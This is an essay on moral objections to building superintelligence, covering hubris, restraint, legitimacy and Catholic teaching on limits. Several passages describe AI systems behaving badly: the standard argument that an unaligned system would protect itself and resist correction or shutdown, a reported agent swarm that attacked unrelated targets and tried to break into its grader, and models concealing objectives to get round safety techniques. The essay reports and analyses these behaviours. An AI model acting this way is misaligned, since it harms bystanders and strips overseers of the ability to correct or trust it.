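# Ethical objections to building superintelligence: hubris, moral restraint and the legitimacy of concentrated power

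## What superintelligence is and the three kinds of moral objection to building it

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. None exists yet, but several of the world's largest technology companies say they are trying to build one. Critics, including philosophers, religious thinkers and AI researchers, think this is wrong, or at least that the companies are going about it wrongly. Some object that the attempt is arrogant, some that it endangers people who never agreed to the danger, and others that nobody has the right to hold the power a superintelligence would give its owners. Critics often raise these objections together, but they rest on different grounds, and a developer would have to do different things to meet each one.

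### The terms of the debate

The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do many things worse than a single person does, such as hold a conversation. Present AI systems don't qualify either, because they do better than people in some fields and worse in others.

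American officials now use the word differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The moral debate is not about super intelligence in this sense, which includes any chatbot.

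Several features that Bostrom expected of a superintelligence explain why people argue about it in moral terms. It could make its own plans, so "tool" may be the wrong word for it. Its owners could copy it at almost no cost beyond the hardware. Going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days instead of years. He also listed weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" among the technologies it could develop, which makes superintelligence a question about power as well as safety.

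Three other terms recur. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend; an aligned system can still do great harm if those people intend harm. *Safeguards* are the technical, legal and institutional measures meant to keep a system safe and its owners accountable, such as tests before release, outside inspectors and liability law. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential", and they prefer to reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The wider sense is more useful for the ethics of superintelligence because it includes a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would leave humanity alive but still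 be among the worst outcomes.

### Who is building it, and how near it looks

The developers, meaning the companies and any states trying to build superintelligence, speak of it as near. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, expects people to be using it "in the next few years", and his company, Meta, has reorganised its AI research around the term. Microsoft announced a "Superintelligence Team" in November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he thought it likely if the long-standing link between computing power and capability held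 for another year or two. The most detailed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group outside the companies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

The forecasters define a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is close to superintelligence, although Bostrom's definition requires a vast margin. The arrival date for the superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much. The group changed its mind mainly because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic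 now makes progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model used by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent. The evidence for short timelines is therefore also evidence that their model was wrong, and they have no firm explanation of why.

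Past forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that professional forecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, surveys reactions to the METR estimate and acknowledges that plenty of sceptics remain. One of the commentators he covers, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030. If building superintelligence is wrong, it is wrong whether it happens in 2027 or 2030, but the date affects how much time is left to develop safeguards and to hold any public decision on whether to go ahead.

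### Why an unaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic

Much of the moral debate rests on one argument, and the remaining objections are deliberately made without it. The version of that argument below draws on Swoboda and colleagues and on *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

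1. **AI will not stop at the human level.** AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. An AI able to improve AI could start a chain of ever faster improvements, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and named an "intelligence explosion".
2. **Its goals will probably be somewhat wrong.** People find it hard to state exactly what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. Intelligence alone does not repair the mistake, because a very capable system could have a quite arbitrary aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
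3. **Almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself.** A machine that somebody has switched off achieves nothing. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping its goal unchanged therefore help with nearly every aim, including harmless-looking ones.
4. **It will resist correction.** When people notice the fault and try to change the goal or shut the system down, they stand in the way of what it is pursuing.
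5. **Its resistance will succeed.** A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and technology could foresee their countermeasures and defeat them. From then on, humanity's future depends on goals that no human chose.

This argument is about *unaligned* superintelligence. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could coherently have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, and he noted that its designers would choose its original motives. The dispute is over how likely designers are to choose good motives and to succeed in giving the system the motives they chose. MIRI expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. Amodei (2026) rejects this framing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risk isn't fixed. It depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can look inside it and whether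 they hold it back when something seems wrong, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. Nobody can measure the probability directly. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested 10 per cent within twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent on another, and MIRI quotes both figures.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The usual reply is that a system could understand what people value without being moved by it, as a fraudster does. Other sceptics expect people to have several chances to step in before a disaster, which is a reasonable hope if progress is gradual but not if the last stage takes only days. The most common objection in newspapers is that talk of extinction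 distracts from the harms AI does now. This objection concerns where public attention should go, so even if it is right, it does not refute any of the five steps.

Some evidence now comes from real systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident earlier that year involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was slight. The incident supports the claim that capable systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend. It does not show that people would be unable to stop a stronger system, and most of the disagreement about extinction is over whether they could.

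### Three objections that people run together

The charge of *hubris*, or excessive pride expressed in action, concerns the builders' attitude and aims. Developers may overestimate their own ability (overconfidence), seek a mastery that humans should not seek (overreach), or decide for everyone else without authority (self-appointment). A critic can make this charge before anyone has come to harm.

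The objection from *moral restraint* concerns what developers may do to others. Restraint here means holding back, for moral reasons, from something one could do and would gain from. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a motorist driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to drive more slowly, and Häggström answers that the driver has to stop. The comparison alone shows only that the driver is foolish. It supports a moral objection if everyone else is also in the car and most of them never agreed to be there.

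*Legitimacy* is the right to hold and use power over others, which is different from using that power well. Developers have accepted in principle that legitimacy matters. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits within which AI systems operate, and acknowledged that the company did not yet know how to arrange this. Legitimacy would matter even if a system never malfunctioned, because somebody would still have to decide what it will and will not do, and for whom.

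An imaginary case shows how the objection from legitimacy differs from the other two. Suppose that a small team builds a superintelligence in secret. Its members are humble people who doubt their own judgement, invite criticism from one another and do not seek mastery. They are also careful, and take each step only when they have excellent reason to think it endangers nobody. The system they build is safe and does what they ask. The team can hardly be accused of hubris, and it has broken no duty of restraint, because it exposed no one to any appreciable danger. Yet a handful of people now possess something that could disarm a nuclear power. Nobody else chose them, knows what they have or could take it away. Everyone else on Earth lives at their discretion, even if they never use the system against anyone.

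The case works only if "careful" describes the team's conduct beforehand, because a team that gambled with other people's lives and happened to win would still have wronged them. A critic may also dispute "humble", on the grounds that deciding for the whole world in secret is arrogant however modest the team feels. That reply appeals to self-appointment, the form of hubris that overlaps with legitimacy. But the secret laboratory's problem is that it lacks authority, and it would still have no right to proceed even if the team were modest and seriously doubted that right.

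Changing the details shows that each of the other objections can also apply on its own. If the same humble team had a mandate from every parliament in the world, but its project carried a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the team would be entitled to decide on some theories of legitimacy, but the objection from restraint would apply in full. If instead a vain man, convinced that he could not fail, ran a project that the public had authorised and that competent engineers had made safe in spite of him, only the objection from hubris would remain.

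### Wrong without safeguards, and wrong even with them

"It is wrong to build superintelligence" can mean that it is wrong until adequate safeguards exist, or that it would be wrong however good the safeguards were. OpenAI's position is conditional. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, to be loosened as safety methods improve. The value of such a condition depends on the test for meeting it, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post does not say where the first limit should lie, who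 would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

Restraint mostly supports the conditional claim. If building superintelligence is wrong because it endangers others, it becomes less wrong as the danger falls. It may still be somewhat wrong, because some risk always remains, and a person who thinks that any serious risk requires consent will want that consent as well as good engineering. Overconfidence is also a conditional objection, because trusting safeguards is no longer presumptuous once they have passed hard tests. Overreach does not depend on safety in this way, because someone who believes that humans should not seek this kind of mastery has no reason to be reassured by a project that achieves it safely.

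Even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding, according to an OpenAI post quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). If so, alignment is not a sufficient safeguard. OpenAI's proposed remedy is to cap the gap between AI and people, so the objection is to going too far too soon and is not quite unconditional.

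The objection from legitimacy supports the claim that building superintelligence is wrong even with *technical* safeguards. Alignment can strengthen the objection, because a perfectly obedient system gives its owners more dependable power than a disobedient one. Legal and institutional safeguards help more, provided that outsiders can enforce them. A court or regulator that can overrule the owners reduces their power to act at will, while rules that a company writes and can rewrite itself do not. Even then, holding developers to account for what they do with a superintelligence does not settle whether they were entitled to build it. A proper public decision could in principle remove this objection, unlike the one from overreach. That is why the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition, made lifting the ban depend on strong public support as well as scientific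 agreement about safety.

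## The charge of hubris and what it has to prove

The word "hubris" has changed in meaning since classical Athens, where *hybris* was a crime as well as a fault of character. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* describes it as shaming another person for the pleasure of feeling superior, so it required a victim. In modern English, hubris still involves pride but usually doesn't imply a victim, so a researcher working alone can show it just by thinking too highly of himself.

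In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein wants to "banish disease from the human frame" and imagines a new species blessing him as its creator. He makes a living creature from dead body parts, and it becomes a killer. Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, reads the novel as a warning against hubris and applies it to the people now trying to build superintelligence. He thinks that they, like Victor, mix real benevolence with a desire for power and glory. Amodei has a benevolent hope like Victor's, that AI will cure most major diseases within ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

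But the novel leaves open what Victor did wrong. Perhaps nobody should make life at all, or perhaps he only misjudged what he could foresee. Skidelsky also mentions a reading in which the creature turned violent because its maker found it repulsive, and a kinder Victor would have avoided the disaster. Late in the book, Victor destroys a half-finished companion for the creature after asking himself what right he has to endanger every later generation. Each reading suggests a different accusation against an AI company. Nobody can use the plot to settle which is right, since Shelley chose how the experiment would end.

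### Three accusations and one argument

The modern charge also combines three accusations. A developer shows *overconfidence* by trusting, without good evidence, that an alignment method will work on a system far more capable than any it has been tried on. Skidelsky's historical example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who expected science to predict every stable process and control every unstable one, and who proposed diverting hurricanes with hydrogen bombs. (Skidelsky takes some of his material on von Neumann from a novel, Benjamín Labatut's *The MANIAC*, so the example is better as illustration than as history.) *Overreach* means seeking a mastery that humans should not seek, whether or not they would succeed. *Self-appointment* means deciding for other people without the authority to do so, even if the developer is right about every technical question.

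Set out in steps, the argument against the developers runs as follows:

1. The builders' confidence or ambition exceeds its warrant.
2. To act on confidence or ambition of that kind is to show a vice.
3. An act that shows a vice is wrong.
4. So it is wrong to build superintelligence in the way they are building it.

The accusations all rely on the word "warrant", but it means something different in each. Evidence warrants confidence, and a mandate warrants a decision on other people's behalf. Whether an ambition is warranted depends on the proper place of human beings, which some writers describe using the Tower of Babel or the philosopher Michael Sandel's idea of life as a gift. A critic has to choose one standard and keep to it, because showing that a chief executive has no mandate, for example, does not show that he has overestimated his engineers.

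Critics also need evidence about the builders, but some offer guesses about their inner lives instead. The newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan wrote that the people creating and funding AI want, "possibly unconsciously, to be God". In *If Creating AI Is ‘Playing God,’ Make the Most of It*, published in New Ideal, the philosopher Ben Bayer replies that she gives no real evidence of anyone's unconscious desires. He is right, and it is hard to see what a developer could say or do to disprove her claim. The first step of the argument is stronger if it concerns things outsiders can observe, such as what developers predict, how they react when a prediction fails and whom they allow to overrule them.

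### When confidence becomes a vice

Overconfidence is not always a vice. Most experimental drugs fail, so a researcher who privately expects hers to succeed is probably wrong about the odds. Few people would call her arrogant, partly because medicine needs people willing to try, and partly because others involved in the trial can stop her. A vice is also a settled habit, so one bad forecast is not enough to establish it. Calling overconfidence a vice becomes plausible when it is habitual and the people who would be harmed by a mistake cannot correct it.

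In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks which traits people need to live well when nobody can tell what the next technologies will do. One of the twelve she lists is humility, the opposite of hubris. It means recognising the real limits of human knowledge and ability, keeping a sense of wonder at the world's power to surprise us, and giving up the blind faith that new technology must bring greater control. An engineer could be humble in this sense and still be very ambitious, as long as she planned for being wrong. She would look for flaws in her own design, want colleagues who would point them out, and prefer steps she could reverse.

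The preference for reversible steps is a problem for anyone building superintelligence. If the argument about unaligned systems is even roughly right, there is a point after which nobody can undo the mistake, and a habit of learning from errors is of little use there. Vallor's account does not specify how good a developer's evidence must be before going past that point, but it does rule out doing so on faith.

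### Does a bad character make an act wrong?

Even if a developer is arrogant, it does not follow that he acts wrongly by building. The philosophers most sympathetic to that inference are virtue ethicists, who explain right action in terms of good character. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person, acting in character, would do in the circumstances. But a bad motive does not by itself make an act wrong by this criterion. If a humble developer would have built the same system in the same way, an arrogant one acts rightly by building it, even if his character is not admirable. To infer wrongdoing directly from vice, critics need something like Michael Slote's stronger view in *Morals from Motives* (2001) that the motives behind an act determine whether it is right.

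The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a well-known difficulty for that view by imagining a prosecutor who acts out of malice. If the malice makes the prosecution wrong, the prosecutor ought to drop a case that a fair-minded colleague ought to bring. John Stuart Mill judged motives and acts separately. He thought that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right even if he hopes to be paid, and that the motive affects only our opinion of him. Mill's answer seems the better one here. People may think badly of the vain man whose project is both safe and publicly authorised, but it is hard to say what he ought to stop doing.

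Critics can still use Hursthouse's criterion to argue that a humble person would not build superintelligence now. But to explain why, they have to cite the danger, the missing mandate or some limit on what humans should attempt. Building it is then wrong because of those facts, and humility is the trait that helps a person notice them.

Character matters more as evidence. A patient who learns that her surgeon never admits a mistake has reason to look for another surgeon, even if the operation is the right one. The strength of that reason depends on what else she can check. Outsiders can check rather little about AI, and the developers themselves may be becoming less able to check it. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by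 concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". When less can be measured, everyone depends more on the builders' judgement. Evidence of arrogance is then a good reason for outside testing and for giving somebody else the power to stop a project, though it doesn't prove that the project is wrong.

### Playing God without a God complex

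Another way to defend the charge is to apply it to the act instead of the person. In *How to Play the “Playing God” Card*, Mizrahi distinguishes a "God complex", a narcissistic personality, from "playing God", which people can do without being narcissists. Most writers take the phrase "playing God" to mean interfering with nature or with God's creation. Mizrahi finds this too narrow and starts from the traditional idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a being could never lose control of a technology, be surprised by it or misuse it. People play God when they pretend the same is true of them.

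Mizrahi's scheme has two premises: people morally should not play God, and using a certain technology amounts to playing God. The conclusion is that people morally should not use that technology. Three critical questions test the second premise.

1. *Could it get out of human control, since people are not all-powerful?* For superintelligence, some of the builders' own experts think so. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of it permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
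2. *Could it have consequences that people do not foresee, since they are not all-knowing?* This is close to certain. Anyone who could foresee everything a superintelligence would do would have to be about as capable as it is.
3. *Could people misuse or abuse it, since they are not perfectly good?* Even an aligned system could serve bad people. Anthropic's prospectus lists malware and attacks on infrastructure among the misuses of its models, and warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power.

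Mizrahi treats the argument as defeasible, meaning that true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The argument gets stronger as more of its questions are answered yes. The answers also show what work is needed. In his example of autonomous weapons, a yes to the question about control calls for safety engineering, and a yes to the one about misuse calls for law. Atheists can use the scheme too, because people fall short of the idea of God whether or not God exists.

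The answer to all three questions is yes for superintelligence, which makes the argument as strong as it can be. But the answers are also yes for the printing press, which escaped the control of church and state, changed Europe in ways no printer foresaw and spread manuals for hunting witches. Asking only whether something could happen is too easy a test, because it ignores how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could repair it. Superintelligence may differ enormously from the printing press in these respects, but then the size of the risk is what matters.

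The philosopher John Weckert had already complained that if the objection rests entirely on consequences, talk of playing God adds nothing to ordinary risk assessment. Mizrahi replies that his scheme compares human beings with a concept and does not claim that one event will cause another. He adds that its conclusion is about what is morally right, whereas arguments from consequences are about what suits a person's goals. Both points describe the scheme's form fairly, but each critical question is about what might happen, so much of Weckert's complaint stands. Mizrahi himself says that "playing God" arguments invite people to think carefully about how a technology could go wrong, and that three yeses are a good reason not to use it until people understand the dangers better. That is useful advice, but it does not identify a wrong separate from those dangers.

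### Is mastering nature a fault at all?

One blunt answer to the accusation of overreach is that human beings normally gain control over nature. Bayer recalls that religious critics in the nineteenth century opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they believed God had ordained women's pain. If using it was playing God, he thinks people should play God more often. He admits that some meddling ends in disaster, citing Walter Freeman, the American doctor who promoted lobotomy despite poor results and criticism from more experienced colleagues. Hundreds of patients died unnecessarily. Bayer blames Freeman's criminal ignorance, which is a different fault from playing God.

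This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to mastery as such, because a limit that forbids both superintelligence and anaesthesia is not believable. It works less well against the other accusations. If Freeman had operated without his patients' consent, he would have wronged them even if he had been a brilliant surgeon. The comparison also assumes that the builders gain control, as a doctor gains power over pain with anaesthesia. A superintelligence might leave its makers with less power than they had before, in which case "mastery" would be the wrong word.

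In *Playing God*, Volkman goes further than Bayer and argues that striving past our limits is part of human excellence. He thinks it is unethical to see a way to reduce illness or poverty and not pursue it. He is replying to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted to halt work on several technologies, including advanced AI. Volkman thinks it is also hubris to suppose that anyone knows whether the benefits are worth the risks, so he rejects both a moratorium and blind enthusiasm. He proposes developing technology in a free and decentralised way, because human arrogance does the most harm when one group can impose its vision on everyone else.

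That remedy fits superintelligence badly. Decentralisation was supposed to prevent a single error from harming everyone, but a handful of very large companies are building superintelligence, and one error could cause that harm. A reader who accepts Volkman's defence of technology therefore has reason to worry about the people building superintelligence.

A more moderate version of the charge of overreach does not depend on a permanent limit. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026). On this view the ambition is premature, and people could in principle grow into it. But Amodei also called the passage to this power inevitable, and anyone who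 believes that will see little point in waiting until humanity is ready.

### Builders who publish the odds

The charge of hubris is hardest to prove against a developer who openly says that the project may end in catastrophe and then carries on with it. Several leaders of AI companies and senior researchers have done this.

- In July 2023 Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, as Fortune (2023) reported.
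- By June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, had put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20 per cent. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had called the underlying risk "pretty high", but said he was optimistic because people would rally as the danger grew. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives both statements.
- On 17 September 2025 Amodei said that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance of their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).
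- In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios also reported his view that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.
- In the same month Altman said that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

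These figures do not all describe the same event. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Estimates from outside the big companies vary even more. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the percentages are not based on data. She is right that they are not measurements, but the charge of hubris depends on what the builders believe, and a sincere guess is good evidence of that.

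"Overconfident about safety" poorly describes someone who believes there is a one-in-four chance of disaster. Anthropic's prospectus is further, though weaker, evidence against overconfidence. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that the company's models will develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. However, companies offering shares to the public must disclose risks and have legal reasons to list too many, whereas Amodei gave his 2023 estimate more than three years before the prospectus appeared.

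These people also do not play God as Mizrahi defines it, at least in what they say, because they do not pretend to be in full control. Mizrahi would answer that using such a technology already amounts to pretending. But a bus driver who warns his passengers that the bridge may collapse, and then drives on to it, is not pretending that the bridge is sound. Either he is reckless or he thinks the journey is worth the risk. In both cases his passengers have a serious complaint about something other than overconfidence.

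A developer may still be overconfident in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A developer may also be too sure that the world is safer with his company in the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent if it stays out and 20 per cent if it takes part. It has admitted a terrible risk, yet its case for building depends on a difference of five points, while Amodei's own published range, 10 to 25 per cent, is fifteen points wide. If the company has overestimated the first figure or underestimated the second by more than five points, it is making things worse.

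Altman's position has a different weakness. If a 10 per cent risk is unacceptable and nobody knows how to estimate the actual risk, he cannot know that it is acceptable. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he would disappoint his investors if he had to pause or stop. To continue, he has to be confident that he would recognise the moment to stop and that it has not already passed.

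Self-appointment fits these cases much better, and the more seriously the developers take their own risk estimates, the better it fits. If the risk were negligible, there would be little for anyone else to decide, but at 10 or 20 per cent the choice to continue is a choice about other people's lives. In an interview broadcast in November 2025, a journalist asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one", he replied, as Fortune (2025) reported. He called himself "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people make these decisions, and described the development of AI as an experiment on which his company is trying to put guardrails, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Musk's attitude is more casual. He said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen,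 which is a private preference about an outcome that everyone would share.

In Amodei's defence, he has asked for years for regulation, which would take some of the decisions away from him. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered that August, he called it an "outrageous lie" that he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. This is a good answer to the suggestion that he craves power, but it does not fully answer the charge of self-appointment, because people can exercise authority that nobody gave them without enjoying it or thinking themselves unique. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting him set the pace, since his company is winning the race. Amodei also argues that if careful companies did not build AI, humanity would lose the benefits or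 authoritarian powers would get it first. If he is right, that may excuse going ahead, but the judgement is still his company's. When several groups can each act alone, the most optimistic of them tends to decide for all, an effect philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

### What would count as evidence

Overconfidence is the easiest accusation to test. Developers often predict what a new model will be able to do, whether a safeguard will hold and how soon a known fault will be fixed, and these predictions can be checked without waiting for a catastrophe. If the outcomes are regularly worse than forecast and developers don't change how they forecast, the accusation is sound. They could disprove it by saying in advance which test results would make them stop, letting outsiders run the tests, and stopping if those results came in. Publishing estimates of the risk of doom is not enough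 to disprove the accusation, because developers can be realistic about the danger and still be far too confident in their ability to reduce it.

Facts alone will not show that building superintelligence is overreach. Critics also need an account of human limits that rules out superintelligence but allows anaesthesia, and they need to persuade people who do not share their religion. If every such account turns out to depend on the danger of superintelligence or the lack of consent to it, overreach is not a separate objection. The claim that humanity is not ready for superintelligence is easier to investigate. It would be stronger if governments and courts proved unable to control existing AI, and weaker if they managed well.

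Whether the companies appointed themselves depends on who made the decision and who could have reversed it. Their leaders admit that nobody chose them for this. A good safety record, good intentions or many customers would not change that, since people who pay for a chatbot have not thereby voted to build superintelligence. The charge of self-appointment would fail if a public body with real power to refuse the project had considered it and allowed it.

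## The religious and humanist case for accepting human limits

Anyone who calls superintelligence an overreach has to explain which human limits deserve respect, a question religious thinkers have long worked on. The most detailed recent answer is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, about artificial intelligence, written for Catholics and everyone else "of goodwill". According to the Vatican's announcement of 25 May, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that began the Church's modern teaching on society and the economy. He wants societies to be able to slow AI down, oversee it and take part in decisions about it, but he does not condemn it.

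### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

Leo builds his argument on two stories from the Bible. In Genesis, a people who fear being scattered settle on a plain and start building a city with a tower meant to reach heaven, hoping to "make a name" for themselves. They end up unable to understand one another, and scatter after all. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court hears that Jerusalem is in ruins. He gets the king's permission to go there, inspects the damage, calls the families together and gives each a section of the wall to rebuild.

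Leo faults the builders of Babel for their pride, their belief that they could do without God, and a uniformity that left no room for difference, whereas a familiar reading faults them for aiming too high. Nehemiah's project was also ambitious, but he listened to people's concerns and let everyone share the work. Leo therefore thinks the main choice is between these two ways of building, not between accepting and refusing technology.

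The comparison between Babel and Nehemiah's wall supports critics who object to how the companies are building superintelligence. It gives much less support to critics who object to building it at all, because a project in which most of humanity had a real part would resemble the wall more than Babel, however powerful the machine. The story of the wall also lacks the danger that makes superintelligence so frightening, since a family that built its section badly could pull it down and start again, while a mistake in building superintelligence might be impossible to undo.

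### Why a well-behaved AI would not satisfy the pope

Much of the encyclical is about power. Leo borrows the phrase "technocratic paradigm" from his predecessor, Francis, who used it for the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Where this tendency prevails, people start to judge everything, including one another, by the standards of their technology. Leo adds that states used to direct most innovation, but private companies are now the main drivers, often with more resources than governments. A few of them control the data and computing power, set the terms of access for everyone else, and tend to escape public oversight.

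Leo applies this to alignment. He thinks another moral problem would remain even if engineers succeeded in giving AI good values, which many of them regard as the central one. If a few people choose the values, their moral vision becomes part of systems everyone else has to live with, and hardly anyone will notice it there. A "more moral AI" is not enough, he writes, if only a few people decide what counts as moral. He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks developers use, and for communities to be able to make and correct choices instead of merely supervising standards set elsewhere.

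Leo's objection can apply even to a system whose values most people happen to share. A developer could meet part of it by publishing the principles behind its system and inviting comments. But if the company could still ignore every comment, the objection would remain, because the public would have been consulted without deciding anything.

His remedy is to "disarm" AI. This includes freeing it from monopolies and from the commercial and intellectual arms race in which companies and countries compete for more powerful algorithms and more data, as well as banning autonomous weapons. It also means rejecting the assumption that technical power gives people a right to govern. In the shorter term he asks for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and sometimes slower adoption. He tells developers that their work can be a way of taking part in God's creation, so he probably does not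 think the work is wrong in itself.

Leo's demands may conflict when applied to superintelligence. He wants AI to be open and accessible to all, which is a reasonable answer to a monopoly over useful software. But if a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, giving everyone access to it might be more dangerous than leaving it with one company. Leo's argument about who sets the values requires only that the public control the system, not that everyone have access to it.

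### What people would lose without limits

Leo's other argument concerns the hope of leaving the human condition behind. According to *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), the introduction to a collection edited by Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, *transhumanists* want a wide range of enhancements to be developed and people to be free to use them to transform themselves quite radically. Leo also discusses *posthumanists*, some of whom look forward to a stage of evolution in which humans merge with machines. He believes both ideas shape the outlook of some centres of technological power, and that a simplified version has reached the wider public through the media and social networks.

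Leo also worries about how people will treat the weak. If human beings are something to perfect or surpass, he argues, it becomes easier to regard some lives as less useful or less worthy, and to call their suffering a necessary sacrifice. A transhumanist can answer that offering people a choice implies no contempt for those who decline it, just as opticians do not despise the short-sighted. But the eugenics movement of the twentieth century gives Leo some support. It set out to breed better people and forcibly sterilised many of those it considered inferior. Coercion was a large part of that wrong, so the example counts more strongly against governments and companies that push an ideal on everyone than against individuals who want to improve themselves.

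Leo also thinks limits have a value of their own. People often learn compassion and discover that they need others through illness, old age and failure, so humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". He believes that removing all suffering would also extinguish love and desire, because anyone who loves can be hurt. He still considers it right to relieve suffering and welcomes technology that does so. Christians also hope to become "more than human", but they expect this as a gift from God, received through a relationship, rather than something people can manufacture.

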